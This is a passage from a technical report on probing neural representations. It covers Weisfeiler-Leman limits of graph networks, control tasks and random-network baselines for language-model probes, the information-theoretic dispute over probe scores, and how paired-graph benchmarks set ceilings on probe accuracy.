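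**Higher-order tests.** The k-dimensional version of the test, k-WL, colours groups of k nodes instead of single nodes, and each group's starting colour shows which of its members are joined. With groups of three, the starting colours already separate the example, because the two triangles contain two fully joined groups and the ring contains none. In general, as Chen and colleagues show, k-WL can count any pattern of up to k nodes before its first round. (In the numbering that they and Morris and colleagues use, 2-WL is no stronger than 1-WL, so the first improvement comes at k = 3.)

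Morris and colleagues built networks on this principle. The computation these networks need grows quickly, since a graph with 1,000 nodes has about 166 million groups of three. *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (Morris and Rattan, 2019) reduced it by having each group exchange information with only some of its neighbouring groups. Running the ordinary test separately inside each node's neighbourhood takes even less computation, and *Local Fragments, Global Gains* (2023) proves that this is enough to count triangles and four-node cycles. For every k, there are still non-isomorphic graphs that the higher-order test k-WL fails to separate.

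### How often collisions occur

The test succeeds on most graphs. It identifies every tree (a connected graph without cycles). The first round marks the outermost nodes, which have only one neighbour, and later rounds work inwards until the colours determine the whole shape. Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved that the test also identifies almost all random graphs. If a coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes is joined, the probability that the test identifies the resulting graph approaches 1 as the number of nodes grows. The nodes in such graphs have varying numbers of neighbours, so after a few rounds nearly every node has its own colour.

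Real graphs aren't random, so this result doesn't show how often 1-WL fails to tell them apart. Subramonian, Williams and colleagues checked nine standard benchmarks, six of which are collections of graphs, in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023). They sorted each collection into groups of isomorphic graphs, then into groups that 1-WL fails to separate. If both sortings give the same number of groups, 1-WL distinguishes every pair of non-isomorphic graphs in the collection. The table gives the results for five of the collections.

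| Benchmark | Graphs | Non-isomorphic graphs | Groups after one round | Groups after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY (film collaborations) | 1,000 | 537 | 537 | 537 |
| REDDIT-BINARY (discussions) | 2,000 | 1,998 | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,069 |
| PTC_MR (molecules) | 344 | 328 | 315 | 328 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 188 | 175 | 90 | 171 |

Only MUTAG still has collisions after three rounds, and it has very few. On data like this, the score ceiling is close to 100% for almost any property, so a high probe score needs no special explanation.

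The ceilings that do appear in these benchmarks have another cause. IMDB-BINARY contains many identical graphs with different labels, so no classifier that uses only the graph can score above 88.6%. Subramonian and colleagues found the same ceiling for a classifier limited to the 1-WL colours.

Node collisions may be more common in highly symmetric data. Jahin and colleagues study graphs that represent optimisation problems, and report that 1-WL fails to separate some nodes in roughly 6% to 12% of randomly generated problems of standard types. Still, anyone using the theorem to check a probe will usually have to construct the colliding graphs, as researchers later did for paired-graph benchmarks.

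### Is 1-WL a good measure of a network's power?

Researchers who propose a new graph network often compare it with the k-WL tests to show how much "expressive power" it has. Subramonian and colleagues argue that this comparison is a poor measure of what people care about. They surveyed 18 practitioners, who disagreed about what the term means. Ten thought an expressive network should also give similar graphs similar vectors, and eight did not.

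The test does not measure how similar two graphs are. Adding one edge to a graph can change many of its colours, and two graphs that differ by several edges may have identical colour counts. A network that separated graphs just as the test does could therefore be hard to learn from, because the classifier built on it would have to memorise which vectors go with which label. In the benchmarks, identifying a graph exactly gives almost no information about the labels of other graphs. Since the test already separates nearly all the graphs, Subramonian and colleagues conclude that networks are limited on these tasks by generalisation and the capacity of the final classifier.

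The early results on stronger networks are mixed. Morris and colleagues' higher-order networks beat an ordinary one by a few points on most of seven classification benchmarks. On QM9, a collection of 133,385 small molecules, they cut the average error across twelve chemical properties by 54%, although the error on one property did not fall. The lower average error doesn't show that collisions had been the obstacle, because the ordinary network may have kept the relevant information in a form that was harder to use.

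The theorem remains just as useful for checking probes, because the check depends only on which graphs the network cannot tell apart, not on whether the test is a good way to rank architectures.

The criticism matters more for graphs that the test does separate. Subramonian and colleagues trained GIN, which can match the test in principle. On almost all the benchmarks, they found that similarities between its vectors followed the labels more closely than similarities between 1-WL colours did. Training had shaped the vectors around the task, so a researcher can't assume that a trained network keeps every distinction the test makes.

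## 2019 to 2021: random labels, random networks and the dispute over probe scores

The networks that researchers probed for knowledge of language in these years read words in order, and no theorem listed which inputs such networks map to the same representation, so nobody could predict which properties a probe should fail to detect. Researchers instead used controls, repeating a probing experiment with random labels or a random network and comparing the scores. By 2020 they disagreed about what these comparisons measured, and one group doubted whether probing for linguistic properties made sense at all.

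### Labels that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's score could come from the probe's capacity to memorise. They probed ELMo, an LSTM language model that gives each word a vector depending on the rest of the sentence. The probe assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

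For the *control task*, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely. The word then kept its tag wherever it appeared. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence, and "the" as a past-tense verb. Knowing grammar is no help with such labels. The probe has to recognise the word from its vector and remember the tag that goes with it, and for words missing from the training set it can only guess. (Drawing a fresh tag for each occurrence would not have worked, since no probe could then beat guessing on new sentences, however good it was at memorising.)

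*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

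The probes scored almost the same on the real tags, but the large MLPs learned an arbitrary list of tags nearly as well as the real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 12.2 on the random ones, so the extra capacity had added very little accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't help and lowered the two-layer probe's selectivity to 3.4.

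Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached a good score by memorising. In part-of-speech tagging, though, memorising works very well. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag is right 89.9% of the time.

A large probe may also combine features that the network keeps separate. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP probe often tagged singular company names ending in "s", as in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names, and that their linear probe did so less often. They suspect that the MLP picked up signs of being plural and signs of being a name, and combined them itself.

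Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang got the same result with a linear probe (97.2% against 96.6%). But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the original word vectors, which makes it easier to tell which word a vector stands for. The first layer's small lead in accuracy might therefore come from recognising words rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

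The ranking reverses in the second layer's favor only because the probe did worse on the control task there, with 65.2% accuracy on the random tags compared with 71.2% for the first layer. This makes word recognition a plausible explanation for the first layer's lead, but it doesn't establish that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang also leave that question open.

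The control task may be easier than the real one, so selectivity doesn't measure the share of a score that the probe didn't memorise either. In another experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control task linked each word at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7, but a probe can't have memorised more than its whole score.

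### Networks with random weights

The other common control keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained copy. If a probe does as well on the copy, its score can't be evidence of what the network learned.

Zhang and Bowman compared LSTMs trained on several tasks with LSTMs that still had their random starting weights. Their probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, and they varied how much labelled text it trained on. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy for the best LSTM layer of each network.

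| | All probe data (%) | 10% of it (%) | 1% of it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on 63 million sentences | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

With all the data, training the network raised the probe's score by only about 3 points. The untrained network beat the lookup table by 4 points, so its vectors gave the probe some information about the surrounding words.

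Random weights scramble information but usually don't erase it. If you multiply a list of numbers by a random square matrix, you can almost always recover the original list. An untrained LSTM similarly mixes each word with the words around it, randomly but consistently. Zhang and Bowman suggest that, given enough examples, a probe can learn which mixtures go with which tags. With 1% of the data, the probe has too few examples and scores below the lookup table.

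To test this explanation, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single vector. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained network. The trained networks kept less information about neighbouring words but still supported better tagging, which is good evidence that their advantage did not come from helping the probe memorise combinations of words.

Random encoders gave similar results for whole sentences. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built three sentence encoders that combine pretrained word vectors using random weights. One was an echo state network, which processes a sentence word by word, as an LSTM does, but its internal weights are never trained. On ten standard tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting paraphrases, the best random encoder came within 1.7 points of InferSent on average and beat skip-thought by 0.4.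 Wieting and Kiela note that the comparison is a little unfair to skip-thought, which used older word vectors.

Their random encoders had 4,096 outputs, many more than the 300 entries of each word vector. A result Thomas Cover proved in 1965 helps explain why this works. If you map points nonlinearly into a space with many more dimensions, a flat boundary is more likely to separate any two groups of them. So a random network may keep the information in its input and make some of it easier for a linear probe to read, as the untrained digit-reading network in Alain and Bengio's experiment did.

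Hewitt and Liang used both controls together. They ran ELMo's trained word vectors through an LSTM with random weights, and an MLP tagged 97.1% of words correctly from the output, compared with 97.0% from ELMo's trained second layer. Accuracy alone showed no benefit from training those layers. But selectivity was 1.6 on the random network and 8.8 on the trained layer, so the probe had less opportunity to rely on word identity in the trained vectors.

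### The data-processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues objected to the idea behind these controls. They argued that if probing is meant to measure how much information a representation holds about a property, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, and that restricting the probe to make it selective only makes the measurement worse.

Let S be a sentence, T the tag of a word in it and R the network's representation. A probe that outputs probabilities has some average penalty H_q(T | R), and this can never be lower than the true uncertainty about T that remains once R is known. Therefore

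I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A researcher can estimate the right-hand side. A better probe lowers the penalty and brings the estimate closer to the true value, which the estimate can't exceed except through sampling error. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a "false dichotomy", because a probe can learn the task only from information that the representation holds.

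R is computed from S, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S) by the data processing inequality. If no two sentences share a representation, S can also be recovered from R, so I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R) and the two quantities are equal. BERT, a widely used language model, then holds exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does, and so does any untrained network that gives every sentence a different representation. A perfect probe of any such network would therefore measure only a property of the language.

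All of this assumes that no two sentences share a representation. Pimentel and colleagues argued for this assumption in BERT's case without proving it. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so they reasoned that two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to have exactly the same vector. They set aside the limited precision of numbers in a real computer. Nikolaou and colleagues' later proof supports the assumption for standard text-generating transformers. The assumption is false for averaged word vectors, because the architecture guarantees that some sentences share a vector.

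They also criticised control tasks directly. Giving each word a fixed tag removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic problem. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always gets the same tag. The ideal probe for such a task is a lookup table. They also saw no reason to penalise memorising, because people learn vocabulary that way.

In place of random labels, they proposed a *control function*, which strips something from the representation. Theirs replaced BERT's vector for a word in its sentence with a standard vector for the word alone. The gain is then

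gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where c(R) is the stripped version. In part-of-speech tagging, BERT improved on the word-only vectors in just five of eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the total uncertainty about the tags. When the task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, it improved on them in all eleven, by at most 12%.

For Turkish tags, the measured gain was −4.2%. A true gain can't be negative, because c(R) is computed from R and so can't contain information that R lacks. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training a good enough probe on limited data. Their estimates therefore partly reflected how hard the information was to extract, even with the best probes they could find. They acknowledge this and end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

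Zhu and Rudzicz showed in 2020, according to Belinkov, that the control-task and control-function criteria are almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. If so, the choice between the two controls matters less than one would expect from the dispute over them. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Researchers still use random labels despite this limitation. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports selectivity for probes on current language models.

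### Measuring how hard the information is to extract

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed one way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice has a set of vectors and their tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, and it gives the correct tag a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to send that tag. This is close to 0 bits when p is close to 1, and 1 bit when p is one half.

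But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get him one. In the *online* version, Alice sends the tags for the first 0.1% of the data without a probe, at about 5.5 bits each because there are 45 possible tags. They each train the same probe on those examples and use it to encode the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total is small if the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples. A second version counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and gives similar results.

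Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using an MLP with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Code length, real / random tags (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to learn. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter code length for them.

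Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. Tagging accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when random matrices replaced the weights above the word vectors, but the description length was about 50% greater for the random network.

The first ELMo layer is better than the second for parts of speech when measured by code length, with 96,000 bits against 115,000, but the second was better by selectivity. The two measures conflict because selectivity involves a subtraction. If you subtract the code length for real tags from the code length for random ones, the second layer wins again, by 602,000 bits to 419,000. Tags are easier to learn from the first layer, but the advantage of real tags over random ones is greater in the second. These are separate properties, so I see no contradiction, and neither number by itself is enough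 to decide which layer "represents" parts of speech better.

The V-information of Xu and colleagues is another answer. Pimentel and colleagues complained that nobody had defined ease of extraction, but they mentioned V-information as a possible exception. Pimentel's equality no longer applies once the family of predictors is limited, because a trained layer can then provide more usable information than the raw text. Xu and colleagues also proved that researchers can estimate V-information reliably from a finite sample if the family isn't too complex, whereas ordinary mutual information is known to be hard to estimate.

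Someone still has to choose the family of probes, and Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) argue in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. In their example from neuroscience, the pattern of light on the retina determines which objects are in view, so a powerful enough decoder could name them from the retina's activity, even though the retina doesn't recognise objects. An unlimited probe is appropriate for testing whether a property is predictable from the vectors at all. A probe for testing whether a later stage could readily use the information should be no more powerful than that stage. A linear probe only roughly approximates a later stage, since most steps between layers are nonlinear.

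This seems like the right way to settle most of the dispute. Pimentel and colleagues were right about how to measure information, but most people who probed language networks wanted to know what training had done to that information, which mutual information doesn't measure.

### Which errors the controls catch

Random labels can show that a probe is able to memorise, but not that it relies on a correlate of the property, because randomising the labels removes the correlate along with the property. Adi and colleagues' probe was right about 70% of the time about which of two words came first, although it was given an average of word vectors, which cannot hold their order. If they had added a control task that gave each pair of words a random order, the probe could have memorised pairs from the training set but would have had to guess on new ones. Its 70% on new pairs in the real task would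 therefore have looked selective, even though it came from regularities such as "he" usually preceding "was".

Comparing a trained network with a random one detects information that the representation inherits from the input. In the same experiment, random word vectors would still have identified the words, so a probe could have learned many of the same regularities from them. A similar score on the random vectors would have been a useful warning that training had contributed little, but it wouldn't have shown that the order was missing. And if training makes a correlate of the property easier to read, a probe scores higher on the trained network than on the random one even though the trained network doesn't represent the property.

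Neither control gives researchers a case where they know the information is absent. In Hewitt and Liang's control, each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the vectors usually encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that uses a learned prompt to make the language model itself produce the tags. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, but another of the study's tests suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions whether the score on random tags measures the probe alone.

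Training a network on data where a property is of no use doesn't ensure that its representations contain no information about that property. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of the property. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the network's representations.

A collision does supply the missing case. Imagine a large collection of twin pairs for some yes-or-no property, from which someone repeatedly picks a pair at random and then one of its two members. Let X be the chosen input, R its representation and Y the answer. Both members of a pair have the same vector, so after seeing it the answer is still equally likely to be yes or no. One bit of uncertainty remains, as much as there was at the start:

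I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The input determines the answer, so I(Y;X) = 1. Pimentel's equality between input and representation fails here because it assumes that no two inputs share a vector. The inequality still holds, and even the most powerful probe gets 50%, so it no longer matters how powerful a probe should be. The measures of effort give the same result. Xu and colleagues proved that, for any family of predictors, V-information is zero whenever the vectors and the property are independent. Voita and Titov's code can't average less than 1 bit per answer, because mutual information limits how far any code can compress the labels.

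Wieting and Kiela's results contain a small example of a provable limit that can check a probe, though they didn't present it that way. Their averages of 300-entry word vectors, which ignore word order, scored 50.0% on Conneau and colleagues' test for swapped neighbouring words. They then used a random matrix to expand each word vector to 4,096 entries before pooling, which still ignores order. The score for identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained rose from 87.5% to 97.1%, but the score for swapped words was 49.8%. The random echo state network, which processes words in sequence, scored 62.9% on swapped words without training, while the trained InferSent scored 57.3%.

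## Paired graphs and the highest score a probe can reach

From 2019 onwards, researchers built collections of graphs that message-passing networks provably cannot tell apart, in order to compare the more powerful networks they were inventing. A classifier that sees only a graph's vector is in the same position as a probe, so these collections also show what scores look like when the answer isn't in the vector. The same reasoning gives the highest score a probe could reach on any other dataset.

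### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | Graphs | Nodes in each graph | Task | Best possible result for a 1-WL-limited network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | 150 (10 distinct graphs, 15 copies of each) | 41 | Name the type (10 classes) | 10% |
| EXP | 1,200 (600 pairs) | 33 to 73 | Is the encoded formula satisfiable? | 50% |
| SR25 | 15 | 25 | Name the graph (15 classes) | 6.67% |
| BREC | 800 (400 pairs) | 10 to 198 | Separate the two graphs in each pair | 0 pairs |

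The "circular skip link" graphs in CSL come from *Relational Pooling for Graph Representations* (2019). The nodes form a ring, and each node also has an edge to the two nodes a fixed number of steps away. With a skip of 2, every three consecutive nodes form a triangle, so the graph has 41 triangles, while a graph with a skip of 3 has none. Every node in every CSL graph has four neighbours, so 1-WL gives them all the same colour. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (Dwivedi, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) tested networks on CSL with equal numbers of each type in every test set. Without positional encodings, message-passing networks scored 10% with a standard deviation of zero, because they gave every graph the same answer.

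EXP is closer to an ordinary probing task, because its labels describe a property of the graph. In *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020) encoded a logical formula in each graph. In every pair, one formula is satisfiable (some choice of true and false values makes it true) and the other isn't, but 1-WL can't separate the graphs. In *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, Balcilar, Héroux and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 400 of the pairs, used 100 to choose the best version and tested on the last 100. Three standard message-passing networks, GCN, GAT and GIN, all scored 50%.

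A score of 50% doesn't prove that a network has this limit, though. Abboud and colleagues also got 50% from PPGN, a network that can separate these pairs in principle, and better settings didn't help. Balcilar and colleagues got 100% from PPGN on the same benchmark.

The SR25 graphs are even harder to separate. In each graph, every node has 12 neighbours, any two adjacent nodes share 5 neighbours, and any two non-adjacent nodes share 6. Even 3-WL can't separate graphs that share these numbers, and none of the eight networks that Balcilar and colleagues tried separated any of the 105 pairs.

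These benchmarks contain less variety than their sizes suggest. Wang and Zhang (2023) report in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* that the 600 pairs in EXP are built around only three substantially different pairs, and the rest of each graph is padding. Their own benchmark, BREC, has 800 different graphs in 400 pairs. For its 60 simplest pairs, they ran 1-WL on all 11.7 million graphs with ten nodes and found 83,074 that it gave the same colours as another graph. Even 4-WL cannot distinguish the hardest pairs. The best of the stronger networks they tested separated 281 of the 400 pairs.

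### False separations caused by rounding

Twins should have identical vectors, but their computed vectors may differ slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Renumbering a graph's nodes changes the order of addition in many such sums.

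Researchers usually dealt with this by ignoring differences below some threshold. For example, *Weisfeiler and Lehman Go Topological* (2021) used a distance threshold of 0.01 and reported that a GIN could not separate any of its pairs of strongly regular graphs (the kind in SR25).

Wang and Zhang found that no fixed threshold worked for every network. With a threshold of 0.0001, PPGN appeared to separate 392 of BREC's 400 pairs. This is impossible, because PPGN can't do better than 3-WL, which separates 270. When they gave it two sets of renumbered copies of the same graph instead, it wrongly separated 189 of 400. Raising the threshold to 0.1 still left 107 of these false separations. It also hid real separations by other networks. For example, GNN-AK fell from 234 separated pairs to 128, although it separates 222 under a more careful test.

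Their solution was to measure the rounding error for each pair:

1. Make 32 randomly renumbered copies of each graph in the pair, and subtract the vector of each copy of one graph from the vector of a copy of the other.
2. Calculate how large the average difference is compared with the scatter of the differences.
3. Repeat both steps with two sets of copies of the same graph.

For step 2 they use Hotelling's T² statistic,

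T² = 32 × d̄ᵀS⁻¹d̄,

where d̄ is the average difference and S is the matrix of variances and covariances of the 32 differences. A network separates the pair only if T² is above a cutoff for the two different graphs and below it for the copies of one graph. The cutoff is 72.34 for the 16-entry vectors in their experiments. Under this test, PPGN separates 233 pairs, which is within its theoretical limit.

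Wang and Zhang also trained a separate network on each pair to push the two vectors apart. Without this training, a network called DS-GNN separated 80 pairs instead of 222. An untrained network may therefore fail to separate a pair that the same architecture can learn to separate.

### Calculating the ceiling

Benchmarks made entirely of twins are unusual. Most datasets contain only a few, and the ceiling depends on how many there are and how their labels differ. (The derivation for R², the worked examples and the calculation for split twins below are this report's own. They use only standard facts about averages and variances.)

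Let c(x) be the collision class of an input x, meaning all the inputs in the dataset that have the same representation as x whatever the network's weights. For a message-passing network, these are the graphs with the same 1-WL colour counts. Any probe must give the same answer to a whole class, so it does best by choosing the commonest label in each class:

accuracy ≤ average over the dataset of (share of the commonest label in c(x)).

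Suppose a dataset has 80 graphs without a twin and ten twin pairs, and the property is yes-or-no. The best possible probe gets all 80 unpaired graphs and one graph from each pair right, so the ceiling is 90% of the 100 graphs.

Subramonian and colleagues calculated the ceilings of standard benchmarks this way, using a table of the most common label for each class. On IMDB-MULTI, a collection of 1,500 film-collaboration graphs, the ceiling is 63.27%. As on IMDB-BINARY, the whole shortfall from 100% comes from identical graphs with different labels, not from the limits of 1-WL.

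For a numerical property y, the best prediction for a class is the average value of y within it, written E[y|c]. The variance of y has two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y|c]) + E[Var(y|c)].

The first part is the variation between classes, which a perfect probe could predict. The second is the variation within classes, which no probe can predict. Therefore

R² ≤ Var(E[y|c]) / Var(y).

Jahin and colleagues pair a single ring of 4k nodes with k separate rings of four. In this example, k takes each whole value from 2 to 10 equally often, and the probe predicts the number of connected components, which is 1 for the single ring and k for the separate rings. If the nodes have no distinguishing features, every node in all 18 graphs has the same vector.

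With *mean pooling*, the readout averages the node vectors. The average of identical vectors doesn't depend on how many there are, so all 18 graphs get the same vector. Every probe has to predict the same number for all of them, so the highest score it can reach is 0.

With *sum pooling*, the readout adds the node vectors, so it can reveal the number of nodes, 4k. A probe can then work out k, but not which member of the pair it has been given. Its best prediction is halfway between the two answers, (k + 1)/2. The calculation is:

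- The variance of k is 6.67, so the variance of (k + 1)/2 is a quarter of that, or 1.67.
- Within a pair, both answers are (k − 1)/2 away from the prediction. The average of the square of this distance is 7.92.
- The total variance is 1.67 + 7.92 = 9.58, and the ceiling is 1.67/9.58, or about 0.17.

So a probe could reach an R² of 0.17 for the number of components without any information about whether a graph is one ring or several. Graph size correlates with the number of components, because only large graphs can have many.

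The ceiling also depends on the number of layers, because a network with two layers can't separate graphs that 1-WL needs three rounds to separate. A ceiling computed from the final colours is still valid, but it may be higher than necessary.

A trained network may fall well short of the ceiling. Abboud and colleagues made a second dataset, CEXP, by altering half of the EXP pairs so that 1-WL could separate them. If the unaltered pairs are the only collisions, the ceiling is 75%. But an ordinary message-passing network did poorly even on the altered half. They think this was because it was also being trained to fit the other pairs, which look very similar but which it could not separate.

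### Why twin pairs are better than a statistical baseline

Normally, a researcher can only say that a probe's score is unlikely to be the result of guessing. With 200 test graphs and two equally common labels, guessing gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. A score of 55% would not be unusual for guessing, but it could also reflect a weak signal.

If those 200 graphs are 100 twin pairs, a probe gets exactly one member of each pair right, so its accuracy is 50% whatever it learned in training. Any other score, even 99 or 101 correct answers out of 200, would show that some vectors differ when they should be identical.

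This is true only if the probe is deterministic. A probe with random outputs, such as one with dropout still switched on, could get both members of a pair right by luck.

CSL illustrates how sensitive this test is. Dwivedi and colleagues gave the nodes a fixed numbering as an extra feature, which breaks the collisions. Accuracy rose to 76% on the training graphs but was only 10.5% on the test graphs. Without the numbering the score is exactly 10%, so even the extra half point reflects the leak, although 10.5% on its own looks like guessing among ten types. The numbering let the network memorise training graphs but was little help with new copies whose nodes had different numbers.

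Both graphs in a pair must also be in the same set, either training or test. If one graph is in the training set with the label "yes" and the other is in the test set with the label "no", a probe that has memorised the first will wrongly answer "yes" for the second, so memorising pushes accuracy below 50%.

The effect can be large. Suppose a researcher puts a random share r of the graphs in the training set. A test graph's twin is in the training set with probability r, and a probe that has memorised its training data gets that test graph wrong. With probability 1 − r the twin is also in the test set, and the probe gets one of the two right. Over a large dataset,

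expected accuracy = (1 − r)/2.

If 80% of the graphs are in the training set, the probe scores about 10%. The split completely explains this score, though someone who saw it might suspect that the labels were reversed or that the vectors contained the property in some hidden form. Balcilar and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting EXP by pairs.

### Above the ceiling

If a deterministic probe scores above the ceiling, there is a leak or the evaluation is faulty. Memorisation can't be the cause, because the ceiling already allows for a probe that has seen every test graph and its label.

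Balcilar and colleagues found a leak of this kind in ChebNet, an older graph network. It scored 82% on EXP, where the ceiling for 1-WL-limited networks is 50%. Before passing any messages, ChebNet scales the graph's Laplacian matrix by its largest eigenvalue, which depends on the whole graph's structure and differs between the two graphs in most EXP pairs. Untrained ChebNets separated all but 71 of the 600 pairs, and in those 71 the two graphs had similar largest eigenvalues. In practice, programmers often set the eigenvalue to 2 for every graph, and ChebNet then does no better than the other message-passing networks. An auditor could easily miss this leak because the eigenvalue isn't listed among the input features.

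Most leaks are more obvious. Abboud and colleagues gave the nodes random features and raised accuracy on EXP from 50% to between 96.6% and 98.0%, depending on how they drew the random numbers. The learned positional encodings in *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) classify CSL perfectly even with random weights. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a single message-passing layer with its encodings separates most of the pairs in BREC that 1-WL can't.

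Mistakes in the evaluation can look much the same. The supposed twins may not collide, or the researcher may have calculated the ceiling on different graphs from those in the test set. Rescaling the vectors before probing can also cause errors. Researchers often give each entry a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset. If all the graphs collide, the entries differ only by rounding errors, and rescaling makes those errors as large as real differences. The errors might then predict the label if the program that built the graphs numbered the nodes differently for each type of graph.

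### Below the ceiling

A high score below the ceiling is compatible with the theorem, even if the network provably cannot hold the property. Balcilar and colleagues trained networks to count triangles in random graphs, with each node's number of neighbours as an input feature. They scaled the counts to have a variance of 1, so subtracting the mean squared error from 1 gives an approximate R²:

| Network | Mean squared error | Approximate R² |
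|---|---|---|
| MLP that ignores the edges | 0.313 | 0.69 |
| GIN | 0.206 | 0.79 |
| PPGN | 0.0001 | More than 0.99 |

GIN cannot represent the number of triangles, as the ring and the two triangles show. Yet an R² of 0.79 would impress most people who train probes. The MLP achieves most of that score using only the numbers of neighbours, which correlate with the number of triangles. Wang and Zhang warn that such correlates can make tests of whether networks can count small patterns misleading.

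A correlate is usually the best explanation for such a score, but the score alone doesn't prove it. There may be a leak that the probe uses only a little, or that affects only a few graphs. If a dataset has no twins, the ceiling is 100%, so no score can reveal a leak.

A correlate could also match the property on every graph in a dataset. The network's vectors would then determine the correct answer for all of them, and a perfect probe score would accurately describe that dataset. It would be wrong to conclude from that score that the network could recognise the property in other kinds of graphs.

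### Finding the source of a surprising score

When a probe decodes a property that the network supposedly cannot represent, these five checks narrow down the cause. Most of them come from the studies above, but the order is this report's own, starting with the checks that need no new probe.

1. **Recompute the colours.** Run 1-WL on the graphs exactly as the network receives them, with all their node and edge features, and calculate the ceiling. Jahin and colleagues repeat this test after adding features to their graphs, since one badly placed feature can break a collision. If the supposed twins have different colours, the theorem never applied to them.

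2. **Compare the twins' vectors.** Use the trained network and the layer that the probe reads, because an untrained network can hide a leak. Compare the gap between twins with the gap between renumbered copies of one graph, as Wang and Zhang do. It also helps to repeat the calculation with more digits. A rounding error should shrink, as it did for Jahin and colleagues, from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to less than 10⁻¹⁶, while a real difference should stay about the same.

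3. **Renumber the nodes at random.** Do this separately for every graph, then compute the vectors again and retrain the probe. If the score falls, the probe was getting information from the order of the nodes. This can happen even in a network with no explicit identifiers, for example if the readout keeps only the first few nodes.

4. **Remove the encodings.** Take out positional encodings, random features and any number calculated from the whole graph in advance, such as ChebNet's eigenvalue. Removing them one at a time shows which one matters. Since a network trained with an encoding may work badly without it, it is best to retrain the network each time. The twins' vectors should match once the leak is gone.

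5. **Test on twins only.** Keep both members of each pair on the same side of the split. If the dataset has too few twins, build some with the edge-swapping method of Chen and colleagues, choosing graphs as similar as possible to the originals. For a yes-or-no property, a deterministic probe should now score exactly 50%. If it does, and the earlier checks found no leak, the original score came from the other graphs, most likely through a correlate. Any other score means that a leak or a mistake in the evaluation remains.

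## 2023 to 2025: probes report rings and squares in graph networks

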